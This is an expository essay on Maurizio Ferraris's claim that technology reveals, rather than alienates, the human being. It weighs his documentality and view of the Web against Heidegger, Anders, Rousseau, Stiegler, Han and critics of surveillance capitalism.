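# Maurizio Ferraris on technology as a revelation of the human

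## Ferraris's claim and the view it opposes

Maurizio Ferraris (born 1956) is an Italian philosopher who teaches at the University of Turin. He is known for new realism, which holds that the world does not depend on how people interpret it, and for documentality, a theory of what social things such as marriages, debts and states consist of. In recent years he has built a philosophy of technology on both. Its central claim is that tools and machines do not estrange humans from what they are. In his view, humans are incomplete animals that have always relied on devices to live, and new technology makes this condition easier to see. Ferraris set out the argument in *Documanità* (2021), translated as *Doc-Humanity* (2022), and it leads him to be more optimistic about automation than most philosophers of technology.

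### From interpretation to recording

Ferraris trained in hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, when many of its practitioners treated almost everything people know as a kind of text. In *Isteresi ed esteriorizzazione dell'umano*, an interview for the journal *Lo Sguardo*, Fossati Levi (2023) asked him to retrace his path from there. Hermeneutics put language first and written text second, and the turning point for Ferraris was reading the French philosopher Jacques Derrida (1930–2004). He came to think that this ranking shares an assumption with the view that technology spoils a natural human. Both assume that a complete original comes first and that a technical addition can only corrupt it. Ferraris credits Derrida with most of what followed, including much of his access to Heidegger, and half-jokingly calls him the technical apparatus that made the rest available.

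Ferraris kept Derrida's idea of the trace. Someone who cuts and cleans a stick and then saves it has stored the effort for later use, and a signed contract stores an agreement in much the same way. Ferraris then narrowed Derrida's most famous sentence, that nothing exists outside the text, to the claim that nothing *social* exists outside the text. This makes him a realist, because it allows that mountains and viruses exist independently of anyone's records, even though debts and marriages do not. He developed the point about social things in *Documentalità* (2009) and the broader realism in the *Manifesto of New Realism* (2012).

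Documentality is the theory that social reality consists of recorded acts. The record can be in memory as well as on paper, but a promise that left no trace in any file or anyone's memory would bind nobody. New realism also had a practical side. Gianni Vattimo and Richard Rorty, two leading philosophers of the previous generation, had ranked solidarity above objectivity. Ferraris objects that solidarity needs objectivity, because paying a basic income to a billionaire does not help the poor, and who is poor is a matter of fact.

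*Documanità* organizes these ideas into a system of four books. "Revolution" describes the Web as the largest recording system humans have ever built. "Revelation" is about who we are. "Speculation" is about where we come from and supplies the metaphysics, whose main principle is hysteresis, the persistence of effects after their causes have gone. "Transvaluation" is about where we are going and ends with Webfare, a proposal to return the value that platforms draw from people's data to those people as welfare. The order is part of the argument, since the technical change, which Ferraris calls the documedia revolution, comes first and allows people to notice the lesson about human beings.

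### Alienation and revelation

In the "Instructions for Use" that precede the first book, Ferraris states his thesis that "technology does not bring alienation, but a revelation of who we are".

Alienation is the condition of being separated from one's own nature or activity. Karl Marx gave the classic example in the 1840s. A factory worker makes things that belong to someone else, at a pace someone else sets, until the work and its product seem foreign to the worker. Later critics widened the idea, arguing that people who conduct their lives through machines become separated from something properly human.

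Ferraris accepts Marx's version of the alienation claim for the industrial age. Industrial capital, he writes, "produced goods, generated alienation and made much noise", and he welcomes automation because he expects it to end that kind of toil. Someone who swings a hammer supplies its force and aim, and so works as one of its parts, whereas the Web, he told Fossati Levi, requires nothing of people except their humanity. He argues that there is "no 'human nature' as such", only a project that history keeps revising, and so rejects the wider claim that technology cuts humans off from a nature they once had. His position is therefore narrower than the slogan, since it leaves room for particular machines, under particular owners, to alienate the people who work them.

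Ferraris uses "revelation" to mean making visible a feature that was already there. One of his examples is the IBAN, the long international bank account number. People recognise three zeros in a row at a glance, and four with a little more trouble, but they can hardly tell five from six, so they split the row in two. The limit is old, and a simple technical device both exposes it and helps people get round it. This pattern comes from Derrida's notion of the supplement, an addition that also makes up for a lack.

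Ferraris separates the "structural" from the "natural", so he can hold that technology reveals something about humans even if they have no nature. For him, the one defining trait of human beings is their reliance on a technical complement. This reliance is a relation to things outside the body, so nobody could find it by looking inward.

Ferraris also draws the political conclusion that people are wrong to think of themselves as masters of nature and slaves to technology. He takes Covid-19 to have shown that they do not master nature. He also denies that technology enslaves them, because a person at gunpoint is a slave to whoever holds the gun. He thinks blaming the Internet for populism is as mistaken as blaming the radio for Nazism, and that talk of domination by machines gives excuses both to those who command and to those who obey.

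### Heidegger: technology as a way of revealing

In the gun example, technology is a means that people use for their own ends. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) began his 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology* with this view. He grants that it is correct, even for power plants and jet aircraft, but maintains that it misses the essence of technology.

Heidegger's argument starts from the idea of a means. A means brings something about, so understanding means requires understanding causes. In his example of a silver chalice, the silver, the shape, the religious rite it is intended for and the silversmith all share responsibility for the finished vessel. Together they bring into view something that was not there before. The Greeks called this bringing-forth *poiesis*, and Heidegger reads their word for truth, *aletheia*, as meaning that something has come out of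 concealment. Since making things is one way the world comes out of concealment, he concludes that technology "is a way of revealing".

Modern technology also reveals, but differently. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, whereas mining makes a tract of land appear as a coal deposit, and the coal sits in a stockpile until someone needs its heat. An old wooden bridge over the Rhine left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant turns it into a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger adds that even visitors who still admire the landscape encounter it as an item on a tour company's programme. He calls whatever appears in this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept available for further use. He calls the whole way of revealing *Gestell*, translated into English as "Enframing".

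Humans are subject to it too. Heidegger points to the phrase "human resources" and to talk of a clinic's supply of patients. A forester walks the same path as his grandfather did, but the timber industry now commands his work, because mills need cellulose to make paper for newspapers, which deliver public opinion on demand. Heidegger thinks people never become mere stock, because they also do the ordering. He warns, however, that they may come to see themselves as stock while posing as lords of the earth. They will then believe that they meet only themselves wherever they look, when "precisely nowhere does man today any longer encounter himself".

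That remark contradicts Ferraris almost word for word, although both philosophers speak of revealing. Ferraris means that the Web has made plain a fact about human beings that was already true but had been overlooked. Heidegger means the way things in general can appear to people in a given age, which comes before any such discovery. This kind of revealing always hides something too. When everything appears as stock, people lose sight of other ways of seeing a river or a person, and of the fact that this is only one way of seeing. Ferraris also sees continuity from the first hominid who used a bone as a club to present-day automation, whereas Heidegger sees a break between the windmill and the power station.

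Heidegger was not simply hostile to machines. He wrote that there is "no demonry of technology", disclaimed any wish to revive the past, and thought that reflecting on the danger, perhaps with the help of art, might make a freer relation to technology possible. He also didn't believe that humans were self-sufficient until tools corrupted them; he says nobody is human "solely of himself". Arguing against that idea therefore doesn't refute his main criticism of technology.

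Ferraris's account of the Web gives the charge some support. He describes a system that captures everyday acts that once went unrecorded and turns them into capital, and he told Fossati Levi that data are much better than oil because they are renewable. A Heideggerian would see this as a very clear case of human life as standing-reserve. Ferraris worries that the proceeds go to the wrong people, whereas Heidegger would worry that people have learned to regard their lives as a resource at all, which a fairer division of the proceeds would not change. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, extends Heidegger's analysis to gene editing and generative AI, and argues that technology is pervasively transforming humanity in ways people largely fail to understand.

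### Anders: humans beside their products

Günther Anders (1902–1992), a student of Heidegger's, made the critique more concrete. A German Jew, he fled the Nazis in 1933, lived in exile in Paris and the United States, and settled in Vienna in 1950. His main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), was published in English in 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Dawsey (2026) explains in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* that the book's leading idea is the "Promethean gap", which means that humans can make far more than they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. Factories, arsenals and networks have advanced quickly, while their builders' faculties have changed little. Anders's main example was the hydrogen bomb, whose makers could not adequately imagine its effects or mourn the people it might kill.

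Anders called the feeling this gap produces "Promethean shame". People used to take pride in their inventions, but he thought they now feel inferior to them and are ashamed of having been born rather than manufactured. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* quotes, by way of the writer Nicholas Carr, a passage in which Anders imagines a man in front of a computer for the first time. The man marvels at what the machine can do, and it "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame", but he does not congratulate himself on belonging to so clever a species. This shame can easily lead people to see the human body as a "defective design" in need of engineering, a phrase of Anders's that an essay from the Hannah Arendt Center takes up.

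The same essay quotes his answer to those who say that anyone is free to switch the devices off, which is that devices depend on one another and form a system that "is our world". Someone who stops using them still lives among people who use them, and so cannot leave that world as easily as they could put down a tool. This is a better reply to the gun example than anything in Heidegger, since it explains how people can lose control over technology without any particular person wielding it.

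In the *Lo Sguardo* interview, Ferraris answered Anders by asking what humans were antiquated compared with. He said that the more humans advance as humans, the more trouble they have with their own present and future, because they must adapt faster. He could not picture a hippopotamus complaining about the young people of today, because hippopotamuses lead much more stable lives.

This falls short as a reply to Anders, who answered the question at length by arguing that humans are antiquated compared with the things they make. Ferraris then partly concedes the point, since an animal that struggles to keep pace with its own progress is more or less what Anders described. Ferraris treats as normal what Anders diagnosed as a problem. That may be fair for the ordinary lag between generations, which is all the hippopotamus illustrates, but it doesn't address the case that troubled Anders most,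 in which people can destroy a city and cannot take in what they have done.

The reply does not answer Anders, because he did not believe in a complete human being now in decline. Political Theology Network's *promethean speculations* describes his early theory of the human as an unfinished creature. He illustrated it with a myth he invented, in which the gods bake a world where every being has its purpose, grow bored, and add one more being that they knead but never bake. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) calls him "no nostalgist". Anders and Ferraris start from nearly the same premise, but Anders is pessimistic, so the premise alone cannot justify Ferraris's optimism.

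Ferraris gives a stronger answer to Anders in the prologue to *Doc-Humanity*, where he asks readers to imagine an intensive care unit, or a battery charger, in a world without people. Neither would have any point. If all the purposes of machines come from humans, then humans cannot be obsolete in the sense of having no further use, because anything useful is useful to them. Ferraris is also justified in asking who holds the gun. Dawsey, writing as a socialist, similarly faults Anders for blaming mechanisation as such and so overlooking owners, workers and anyone who might resist.

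### Where the sides part

One question in this dispute is whether humans were ever complete without tools. Here Ferraris opposes Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century philosopher of the state of nature, more than Heidegger or Anders. Another is whether digital technology shows people what they already were or changes them. Ferraris's claim requires the former to be at least mostly true, while Anders held that television had already altered its viewers' character. The last is whether a machine without purposes of its own can be dangerous. Ferraris thinks the fear of machines taking over is misplaced, and in *La pelle* (2025) he stresses that computers do not live, die or want anything. But the same is true of a hydrogen bomb, which is still dangerous.

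## Why Ferraris thinks humans were technical from the start

### Rousseau's complete human and Derrida's supplement

Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) described a state of nature in which humans were healthy, free and content, and he blamed property, the arts and society for most of what went wrong later. Ferraris sees him as the main source of the idea that technology spoils a human who was complete from the start. Ferraris told Fossati Levi that Rousseau hoped to recover this original human by introspection, because he believed he was the one person society had not ruined. Ferraris suggests that this may just have been a flaw in Rousseau's character.

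He also thinks the idea is much older than Rousseau. He sees the human who starts out perfect and can only get worse as a secular version of the human made in God's image. In the Bible, Adam and Eve need tools because the Fall makes them inadequate at a definite moment, and they have to leave Eden and work by the sweat of their brow. The secular version has no Fall, so it is harder to see why perfect creatures would have bothered with tools.

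Derrida found the difficulty in Rousseau's own writing. In *Of Grammatology* (1967) he followed Rousseau's use of the French verb *suppléer*, which can mean to add to something or to stand in for something missing. Rousseau treats writing as a supplement to speech and education as a supplement to nature, and he wants both to be mere additions. But he also says in *Émile* that children are born weak and lacking everything, and that education gives them what they need. If so, nature was incomplete without education. Derrida concluded more generally that anything that can be supplemented already lacked something.

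Ferraris applies this reasoning to bodies rather than texts. He had claimed that nothing social exists outside the text. In conversation with Fossati Levi, he added that if "text" means culture and technique, there would be no humans outside it either, because they would die of hardship. Because this is a claim about survival, it needs support from biology and prehistory as well as from a close reading of Rousseau.

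Ferraris does not discuss a defence open to Rousseau, who accepted that the state of nature might never have existed and used it largely as a standard for judging the society around him. Showing that no humans ever lived in that state therefore does not refute him, though it does count against anyone who thinks people could return to it.

### From standing up to needing help

Ferraris begins his own account with posture. In *Archeologia dello spirito*, Ferraris (2023) argues that the amount of grey matter explains human uniqueness no better than an immortal soul does. Dolphins have bigger brains than humans and can sleep with one half while the other stays alert, but they do not give lectures about humans. He attributes this to their living in water, where nobody can light a fire, sit round it talking, or build a roof over it to keep off the rain. He told Fossati Levi that if humans had stayed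 in the water and dolphins had come out, two dolphins would now be agreeing that humans are smarter than they look.

The claim that dolphins stayed in the water is wrong, since they descend from four-legged land mammals that returned to it about fifty million years ago. The example still shows that a large brain is not enough. It does not show that any clever animal on land would have taken up tools, but Ferraris does not claim this. In *Doppio senso*, Ferraris (2024) says the human leaning towards the artificial was no manifest destiny and might easily never have developed.

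The decisive step on land was standing upright, which Ferraris imagines human ancestors trying and abandoning many times before it became permanent. It freed the hands for making things and gesturing. It also freed the mouth from picking things up, so people can shell peas and chat at the same time. If they still had to grasp everything with their mouths, he says, they would have calloused tongues like horses and could only neigh.

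Standing upright also had drawbacks. Ferraris argues that an upright mother could not bear the weight of a fully developed infant, so human babies are born early and need years of care. In old age, backs and joints fail. He finds this in the Sphinx's riddle to Oedipus, about the animal that goes on four legs in the morning, two at noon and three in the evening. The third leg is a stick, so the riddle's description of the human being includes a tool. An ape may knock down fruit with a stick but never uses one as a crutch, because it can always go back to walking on four legs, which humans cannot do. Ferraris takes seriously Voltaire's joke in a 1755 letter to Rousseau that Rousseau's book made one want to walk on all fours, but that he himself had lost the habit more than sixty years earlier.

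Some of the biology needs correcting. Researchers usually explain the early birth of human infants by the width of the pelvis or the energy a mother can supply, rather than by weight, and they still disagree about it. Ferraris also told Fossati Levi that a cat is born more or less finished, but kittens are born blind, deaf and unable to stand. Human children are distinctive in how long they stay helpless. The main step of his argument still holds, because human children do depend on adults for many years, and the adults rely on tools to look after them.

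Ferraris anticipates the objection that he is arguing backwards, by describing a world full of handles and then concluding that humans needed hands. He answers that he means only that all these activities, from playing an instrument to sitting at a table, require upright posture. That is fair, but it makes upright posture necessary but not sufficient for these activities, since ostriches also walk on two legs and do none of them.

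### Technique inside the head

Ferraris calls the resulting human condition responsiveness, which he defines in *Responsività* (2019) as the irritability of an organism, strengthened by the resources of a mechanism. "Irritability" means the basic capacity of living things to react, as when an eye reddens or someone coughs. A machine has only programmed reactions and a non-human animal has only its organism, whereas humans combine the two. Ferraris places humans halfway between the animal and the automaton, rather than between the animal and the superman as Nietzsche did. Ferraris uses "technique" broadly enough to cover weddings and law courts as well as sticks, since these too are devices that people have made and that shape what they can do.

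Thinking depends on technique in the same way. Ferraris told Fossati Levi that someone who says six times six is thirty-six is repeating a rhyme learned with some effort at primary school, rather than having much of a thought. Multiplying two long numbers is easy with pen and paper and very hard without them. He concludes that natural intelligence already contains a good deal of artificial intelligence, by which he means any learned rule or system of signs.

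*Responsività* adds an example from a supermarket. When the scanner cannot read a barcode, the cashier types in the number printed under it. Ferraris thinks that reading the price is mechanical in both cases, and that the cashier understands it no better than the scanner would have, even though the cashier has a body, memories and attachments.

Even so, he does not count the pen and paper as parts of the mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that a notebook someone relies on can be part of that person's mind. Ferraris prefers to call the mind "embodied" and "equipped". In his view, the notebook is equipment, and the person using it is still a living body with needs.

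He is less convincing when he extends the point to speech and walking, which support it much less well than the times table does. In *Archeologia dello spirito* he compares them to playing the flute. Nobody thinks the flute is natural, because only some children learn it, and he believes people mistake language for a natural endowment merely because all children learn to speak. But children stand up without lessons. In Nicaragua, deaf children who were brought together by new schools from the late 1970s developed a sign language that no teacher had taught them. They needed one another to do it, which supports his view, but they plainly had some aptitude for language that nobody has for the flute.

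### Capitalisation

Ferraris uses the ape's stick again to distinguish human technique from occasional tool use. A great ape that has used a stick to bring down fruit leaves it under the tree, "at least so the experts say", he told Fossati Levi. A human who has prepared a stick keeps it, and so keeps the effort stored in it. Ferraris calls this capitalisation. In a separate review of *Documanità*, Fossati Levi (2023) illustrates it with a flint. Chipping the flint provides no food, but the finished edge cuts up a carcass far better than teeth and nails, and can be used many times.

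Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a flint takes 60 minutes to chip and saves 10 minutes on each carcass. After *n* carcasses the maker has gained 10*n* − 60 minutes:

| Carcasses | Minutes saved | Minutes spent chipping | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | −50 minutes |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 | 300 | 60 | 240 minutes (4 hours) |

By the sixth carcass, the flint has saved the hour it took to make, provided that its owner keeps it and the edge lasts. A hunter who made a new flint for each of thirty carcasses would spend thirty hours to save five. A daughter who inherits the flint saves time from her first carcass, because somebody else has already spent the hour making it. Stored effort can build up over generations in this way.

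By the same calculation, a stick for knocking down fruit takes a few seconds to find and is a nuisance to carry, so it is reasonable for the ape to leave it under the tree. Most people would do the same. To find out whether other animals capitalise, we have to look at tools that are hard to replace.

### Animals that keep their tools

Other animals do keep tools when it is worth the trouble. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire crack nuts with wooden or stone hammers. The hardest nuts require stone, which is scarce there, and primatologists have watched the chimpanzees carry stone hammers from tree to tree and reuse them. New Caledonian crows make probing tools out of twigs and leaves and carry them between feeding sites. While they eat, they often hold a tool under one foot or tuck it into a hole.

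This refutes the story of the stick as a general rule about animals. It is a weaker objection to the more careful version in *Responsività*, where Ferraris accepts that animals can develop techniques and says only that humans, unlike the vast majority of animals, depend on technical supplements. On that version, the difference is one of degree, though a very large one. Human tools store far more effort, and people usually need other tools to make them. A chimpanzee that loses its hammer can eat something else, but a human group that lost fire, clothing, shelter and weapons would not survive long in most of the places where people live.

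Evolution may explain how the gap became so wide. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of early stone tools. Chipping stone injures fingers and spoils pieces. But once a whole group lives by it, those who are good at it tend to leave more children, and the traits that help with toolmaking spread. As toolmaking improves, the group relies on tools even more. Over many generations, a habit that began as an occasional convenience could have changed the toolmakers' bodies. If so, Ferraris is right that technique helped make humans what they are, even though the first steps looked much like what chimpanzees do now.

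### Whether the lack is a fact

Ferraris often describes humans by what they lack. Following Nietzsche and the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, he calls the human a maladapted animal, and *Responsività* says that people with fangs and thick fur would never have wasted their time carving flints. This assumes that the lack came before the tools. Pavanini's account suggests that tools also caused the lack, since our primate ancestors millions of years ago could live without a technically altered environment and we cannot. If blades and cooking took over much of the work of teeth, weak teeth are partly a result of technique.

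Ferraris partly agrees. In *Archeologia dello spirito* he writes that cultural evolution has increased human defects rather than reducing them. Fossati Levi quotes a passage of *Documanità* in which each new supplement fills one gap and opens others. The reviewer's example is the mobile phone, whose owners soon need to stay connected, post photographs and answer messages, needs that nobody had before there were phones.

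A lack can also appear without any change in the body. Pavanini points out that slight short-sightedness is no disability in a society without writing, but in a literate society it makes glasses necessary for everyday life.

Ferraris faced a version of this objection over his example of the zeros in a bank account number, namely that people can live perfectly well without counting zeros. He replied to Fossati Levi that they can, but that they die at thirty-five and live in a totally different society. The figure is misleading, because childhood deaths greatly lowered average lifespans in the past, and many people who reached adulthood lived much longer. People who never counted zeros also still had fire, weapons and medicines. Ferraris is therefore comparing one technical society with another, so we can learn little from his example about humans without technique.

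Dependence is different from lack. Human infants die without care, and adults in most climates die without tools. These are biological facts, but calling this dependence a lack requires comparing humans with something else, such as an animal with fur or a society with opticians. Ferraris tends to make that comparison from within the technical life he is trying to explain. Derrida's principle has the same weakness when applied to bodies. It would be odd to say that human eyes were defective until the telescope let people see the moons of Jupiter.

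Ferraris could drop the word "lack" and keep most of his case. Humans have depended on tools and on one another for as long as there have been creatures he would call human. This is partly true by definition. Ferraris told Fossati Levi that by the time we begin to speak of a human, it already stands upright and uses tools, so an earlier ancestor that managed without tools would not count as human. But the dependence is real, and it is enough to rule out a return to a human life without technique.

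### Stiegler: remedy and poison

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), who studied under Derrida, accepted nearly all of this but came to a much darker view. He held that humans evolved together with their tools. As Pavanini explains, he saw artefacts as a further kind of memory alongside the genes and the nervous system, because a painting or a monument preserves its makers' experience and passes it on. This is very close to what Ferraris means by capitalisation.

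Stiegler combined it with the idea of the *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison. Abbinnett, in *The Politics of Spirit in Stiegler's Techno-Pharmacology*, traces the idea to Derrida's essay "Plato's Pharmacy", which discusses a myth about the invention of writing. A god offers writing to an Egyptian king as a cure for forgetfulness, and the king answers that people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories. Stiegler held that every technique is both remedy and poison. In *Bernard Stiegler*, an interview in The Montreal Review, he complained that Derrida had left behind a philosophy of deficiency, without a positive account of the pharmakon. He thought the decisive question was how to turn a poison into a remedy, and he asked it about every kind of artefact.

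He answered that people have to look after their techniques. Crogan (2023), in *Dis-automation*, describes culture, on Stiegler's view, as a way of taking care of the pharmakon, which he calls "our irreducible technical supplementarity". This adds to Ferraris's account the point that techniques can build up an ability or take it away. A calculator and a memorised times-table rhyme both give thirty-six, and Ferraris would class both as artificial intelligence, but only a pupil who has learned the table can still multiply when the battery is flat. Schools exist partly to make sure that techniques build up abilities.

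Stiegler thought that digital technology was receiving too little of this care. In *For a Neganthropology*, he describes the "net blues" of those who had believed in the promises of the digital era. He presents total automation as the latest stage of a process that includes writing and the machine tool, so he sees as much continuity between old and new techniques as Ferraris does. Stiegler did not oppose technology, however. *Vocabulary*, a glossary from Ars Industrialis, the association he helped to found, warns that the pharmakon can become a scapegoat for people who have been careless with it. Ferraris makes much the same point with his gun example.

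Ferraris has conceded much of what Stiegler would want. *Responsività* says that the union of organism and mechanism produces evil as well as good, and even that the unalienated essence of the human is alienation, since humans have never been masters of themselves and can only exchange one dependence for another. This seems to conflict with his slogan that technology brings revelation rather than alienation. The two claims are consistent only if technology reveals a creature that was never self-sufficient, and such a revelation is not obviously welcome. In *Doppio senso*, Ferraris writes that nature and technique act on each other in a circle that brings progress but is "not necessarily virtuous", because relations between humans and their constructions can always break down. He adds that this double nature makes people unstable and often unhappy.

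The claim that humans have always depended on technique applies to nerve gas as much as to penicillin, so it can't by itself justify optimism about a particular technology. Ferraris also has to show that people are better off depending on that technology than on whatever it replaces, which evidence from prehistory can't establish.

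## What the digital "apocalypse" is said to reveal

"Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for unveiling. The last book of the New Testament is called *Apocalisse* in Italian and Revelation in English, and because it describes the end of the world, "apocalypse" gradually came to mean a catastrophe. In the older sense, a digital apocalypse would mean that digital technology uncovers something hidden.

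Ferraris normally calls the digital "apocalypse" a "revelation". Ferraris (2023), in *L'animale interdisciplinare*, mentions the apocalypse only in its everyday sense, as one of humanity's long-standing fears. Eugeni (2020), in *Le apocalissi del sensibile*, stays closer to the Greek meaning of the word. He argues that technologies for producing and reproducing images and sounds cause an "apocalypse of the senses", because they reveal sensory life to itself and require new sensory habits. Eugeni therefore links revelation with change, while Ferraris tries to keep the two separate.

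Ferraris has connected revolution with revelation for years, but he has changed his mind about which revolutions the Web resembles. In *The Documedial Revolution*, Ferraris (2018) placed it after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, and said that, like them, it was "first of all a revelation". In *Doc-Humanity*, he dismisses this pedigree as "a confused and ambitious heraldry". He argues that people did not need computers to learn that machines can outdo the mind, since whoever first carved a bone to track the phases of the moon already knew it. In *Web tolemaico e web copernicano*, Ferraris (2021) instead compares the Web with the moves from speech to writing and from scrolls to books, and with the invention of movable type. This more modest comparison is easier to defend because it concerns only how people record thoughts and pass them on.

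### Recording comes first

The revelation depends on a technical difference between broadcasting and the web. A radio or television station sent out a message, and recording it was an extra step that people often skipped. The BBC kept wiping its tapes until 1978, and watching or listening left little behind except memories. Someone who plays a video online, by contrast, leaves a record of when they watched, what they commented, whom they sent the link to and how often they came back. As Ferraris puts it, "it is the video that watches us". He calls the change the documedia revolution because it combines a vast growth in documents with media that let many people address many others.

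Most of these documents are not messages. Ferraris calls this layer of documents the "docusphere". He objects to the philosopher Luciano Floridi's description of the Web as an "infosphere", a world of information, arguing that most of it is like a book in Hungarian for someone who cannot read Hungarian. A person who opens videos at random out of boredom leaves traces that mean nothing to that person, but a platform with the right tools can build a profile from them. People's acts become documents, and some of these later become information for those able to decode them.

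In Ferraris's account, nobody planned this. The inventors of the Web intended it to be a learned academy, but it became a bazaar. He told Fossati Levi that the founders of social networks expected to make money by selling advertising space and only later discovered the value of users' data.

The contrast between analogue and digital is not quite accurate, however, because a DVD is digital, yet a player without an internet connection sends no viewing data to anyone. The difference comes from the return connection and a company's decision to keep the data it receives. A video service has to process a request to answer it, but it does not have to store the request for years under the viewer's name. Ferraris writes that in digital media recording comes before communication logically, technologically and ontologically, which makes a business decision look like a necessary feature of the medium.

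### Hysteresis and the million phones

Ferraris takes the word "hysteresis" from the sciences, where a standard example is iron that stays magnetic after the magnet is gone. His own example is the straw that breaks the camel's back, which weighs no more than the others but comes on top of them. He extends the idea to inherited genes, practice and promises, and thinks the Web has made it easy to see by changing the world through recording alone. He divides hysteresis into four functions: recording, iteration, alteration and interruption.

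Recording means that something leaves a trace. Without it, a reader would forget each word on reaching the next and could not understand a sentence. Iteration means that people can use the trace again, and tools can capitalise effort only because of it. Ferraris, following Derrida, told Fossati Levi that ideas depend on it too. A word can express a stable idea only if many speakers can repeat it, whereas Plato put the idea first and its copies second.

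Alteration occurs when repetition or accumulation produces something new. Ferraris gives the example of a million mobile phones in one place, which he says probably means there is a concert. No single location record has anything to do with music, but a meaning emerges when someone combines them all.

Interruption means that everything comes to an end. A computer could collect locations forever without caring why anyone was there, but the people at the concert have limited time and will eventually get tired and hungry. Ferraris thinks this pressure gives the other three functions their purpose and explains why artificial intelligence interests only humans.

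Interruption fits badly with the rest. Traces can be stored, repeated and combined, but the urgency Ferraris describes belongs to the living people who leave them, and a principle of persistence cannot explain why those people die. Ferraris still needs interruption, because without it the concert would be only a cluster of coordinates.

The example also shows how much an observer has to know already, since someone who had never heard of concerts would learn little from the phones. The company holding the data discovers the concert, but the people in the crowd already knew about it. Ferraris's larger claim is that people discover something about *themselves*. Most of them have no access to the data, so they have to make this discovery by reflecting on how much of their lives now leaves a record.

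### What the records make visible

Nexa's *Metafisica del web* (2024), a set of Ferraris's slides, places revelation after documentation and capitalisation. The first thing revealed is that social life rests on records. Two of his former students, Casetta and Torrengo, illustrate this in *Dalla Fiat al web* (2015) with the car maker Fiat. A group of Turin notables signed its founding act on 11 July 1899. Its Lingotto factory opened only in 1923 and has since closed, and the company later merged with Chrysler under Dutch law. Similarly, the University of Turin survived when the authorities closed its main humanities building. Casetta and Torrengo conclude that such things owe their identity to documents rather than to buildings or staff, and that the Web makes this obvious. An electronic ticket, for example, gives its holder the same rights as a paper one.

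Records may be necessary for social things to exist, but not sufficient. The laws of the Western Roman Empire survive in many copies, but nobody acts on them any more, and the empire is gone. Casetta and Torrengo allow that people's intentions play some part in making social things what they are.

They also compare the Web to a virus that becomes resistant to a drug within weeks, which lets biologists watch evolution happen. They argue that in about twenty years the Web went through the stages by which society emerged, from a practical tool to communities and then to their commercial and military exploitation. The comparison is weak because the Web developed among existing states, courts and banks. Casetta and Torrengo accept that online agreements still depend on such institutions, so the Web cannot show how people first created them.

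Ferraris thinks that automation also reveals what people contribute to the economy. In *La Rivoluzione-Rivelazione digitale*, he speaks of a "revelation of work" and defines work both as toil and alienation and as the production of value. Once machines do the toil, people turn out to matter because their needs and consumption give the machines something to do.

The same slides include the question of what painters do in the age of photography. Presumably the idea is that cameras took over the making of likenesses and so revealed that painting had other purposes. But photography also changed painting, and some of what painters did next was new rather than already hidden in earlier portraits.

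### Revelation without a human nature

*Doc-Humanity* appears to contradict itself about human nature. Ferraris denies that it is fixed, but he titles the second book "Revelation: Who Are We?" and calls the technical complement "the only defining trait of human nature". Pezzano (2020), in *M. Ferraris, Documanità. Filosofia del mondo nuovo*, takes the argument to imply a revelation of human nature, and a reviewer for Doppiozero traces the whole book to the maxim "know thyself". If humans have no fixed nature, it is unclear what the Web could reveal about them.

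Ferraris's distinction between the structural and the natural best explains what the Web reveals, which is a structure of dependence. Every human society has a language, but no single language is natural to humans. Similarly, all humans rely on devices and records, but the devices differ, and people's rights, wishes and ideas of themselves differ with them.

Breakdowns offer one way to test this. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Stranded passengers learned how completely an airport relies on records. This supports Ferraris, since an airport using paper tickets and ledgers would have relied on records too. But the breakdown also revealed a new dependence on one company's software, which technology had created.

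The structural reading is consistent, but it means that the digital "apocalypse" reveals rather little. Its answer to "who we are" is only "creatures that depend on devices and records", and knowing what a billion people watched last night adds nothing to that. The reading is also compatible with the criticism that technology changes people. Ferraris writes in a single sentence that technology merely revealed a predisposition that was there from the start and that it made us become what we are. Both claims can be true if dependence is permanent while its forms change. A critic can accept that dependence is permanent and still object to its current form.

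### Han and the fading of things

The philosopher Byung-Chul Han makes this kind of objection in *Non-things*. In Fossati Levi's summary, Han argues that the world is losing its reality as things that used to resist people disappear or become smart and compliant. He draws on Hannah Arendt's idea that lasting objects, such as a table, stabilize human life, and he thinks information is too short-lived to do the same.

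Ferraris answered by joking that every five years some philosopher announces the disappearance of things, or pain, or sex, and that whatever Han eats can't be virtual, because he is still there writing books. His serious argument is that the Web is moving closer to the body. Desktop computers recorded mainly working hours, and laptops and social networks recorded much of the rest of social life. Phones then went everywhere with their owners, and watches now touch the skin. Even a company that offers an immersive tour of Saturn is interested in the visitor's real reactions. Ferraris also notes that people have always lived among gods and stories, though the books of chivalry in which Don Quixote lost himself collected no data about him.

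This shows that platforms need real bodies, but Han is writing about experience. A person can produce accurate data about their pulse all day while looking only at images. The two philosophers may even be describing different sides of the same change. Lasting records are increasingly kept in archives that users cannot read, while what users see disappears as they scroll.

### Surveillance capitalism and the *Anuac* review

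In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argued that technology companies take human experience as free raw material, turn it into predictions about behaviour and sell the predictions. Ferraris rejects the label "surveillance capitalism". He says companies want our money rather than our ideas, and are interested in people as types to profile rather than as individuals to watch. He concedes that others could reuse the data for ideological control, but denies that this is the main purpose of collecting it.

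Persichetti and Santalucia (2021) attack this position in detail in *Maurizio Ferraris*, a review of *Documanità* for the anthropology journal *Anuac*. They credit Ferraris with supplying concepts that the subject lacked, but they think his faith in progress keeps him from looking closely at economics and politics. They trace this failure to his account of humans as maladapted animals who need tools, which they think treats technology as politically neutral. They insist that technology is never neutral. A club does not necessarily direct its user from outside, but a suitably programmed microprocessor can. Most people now own devices that they cannot program and that shape what they do.

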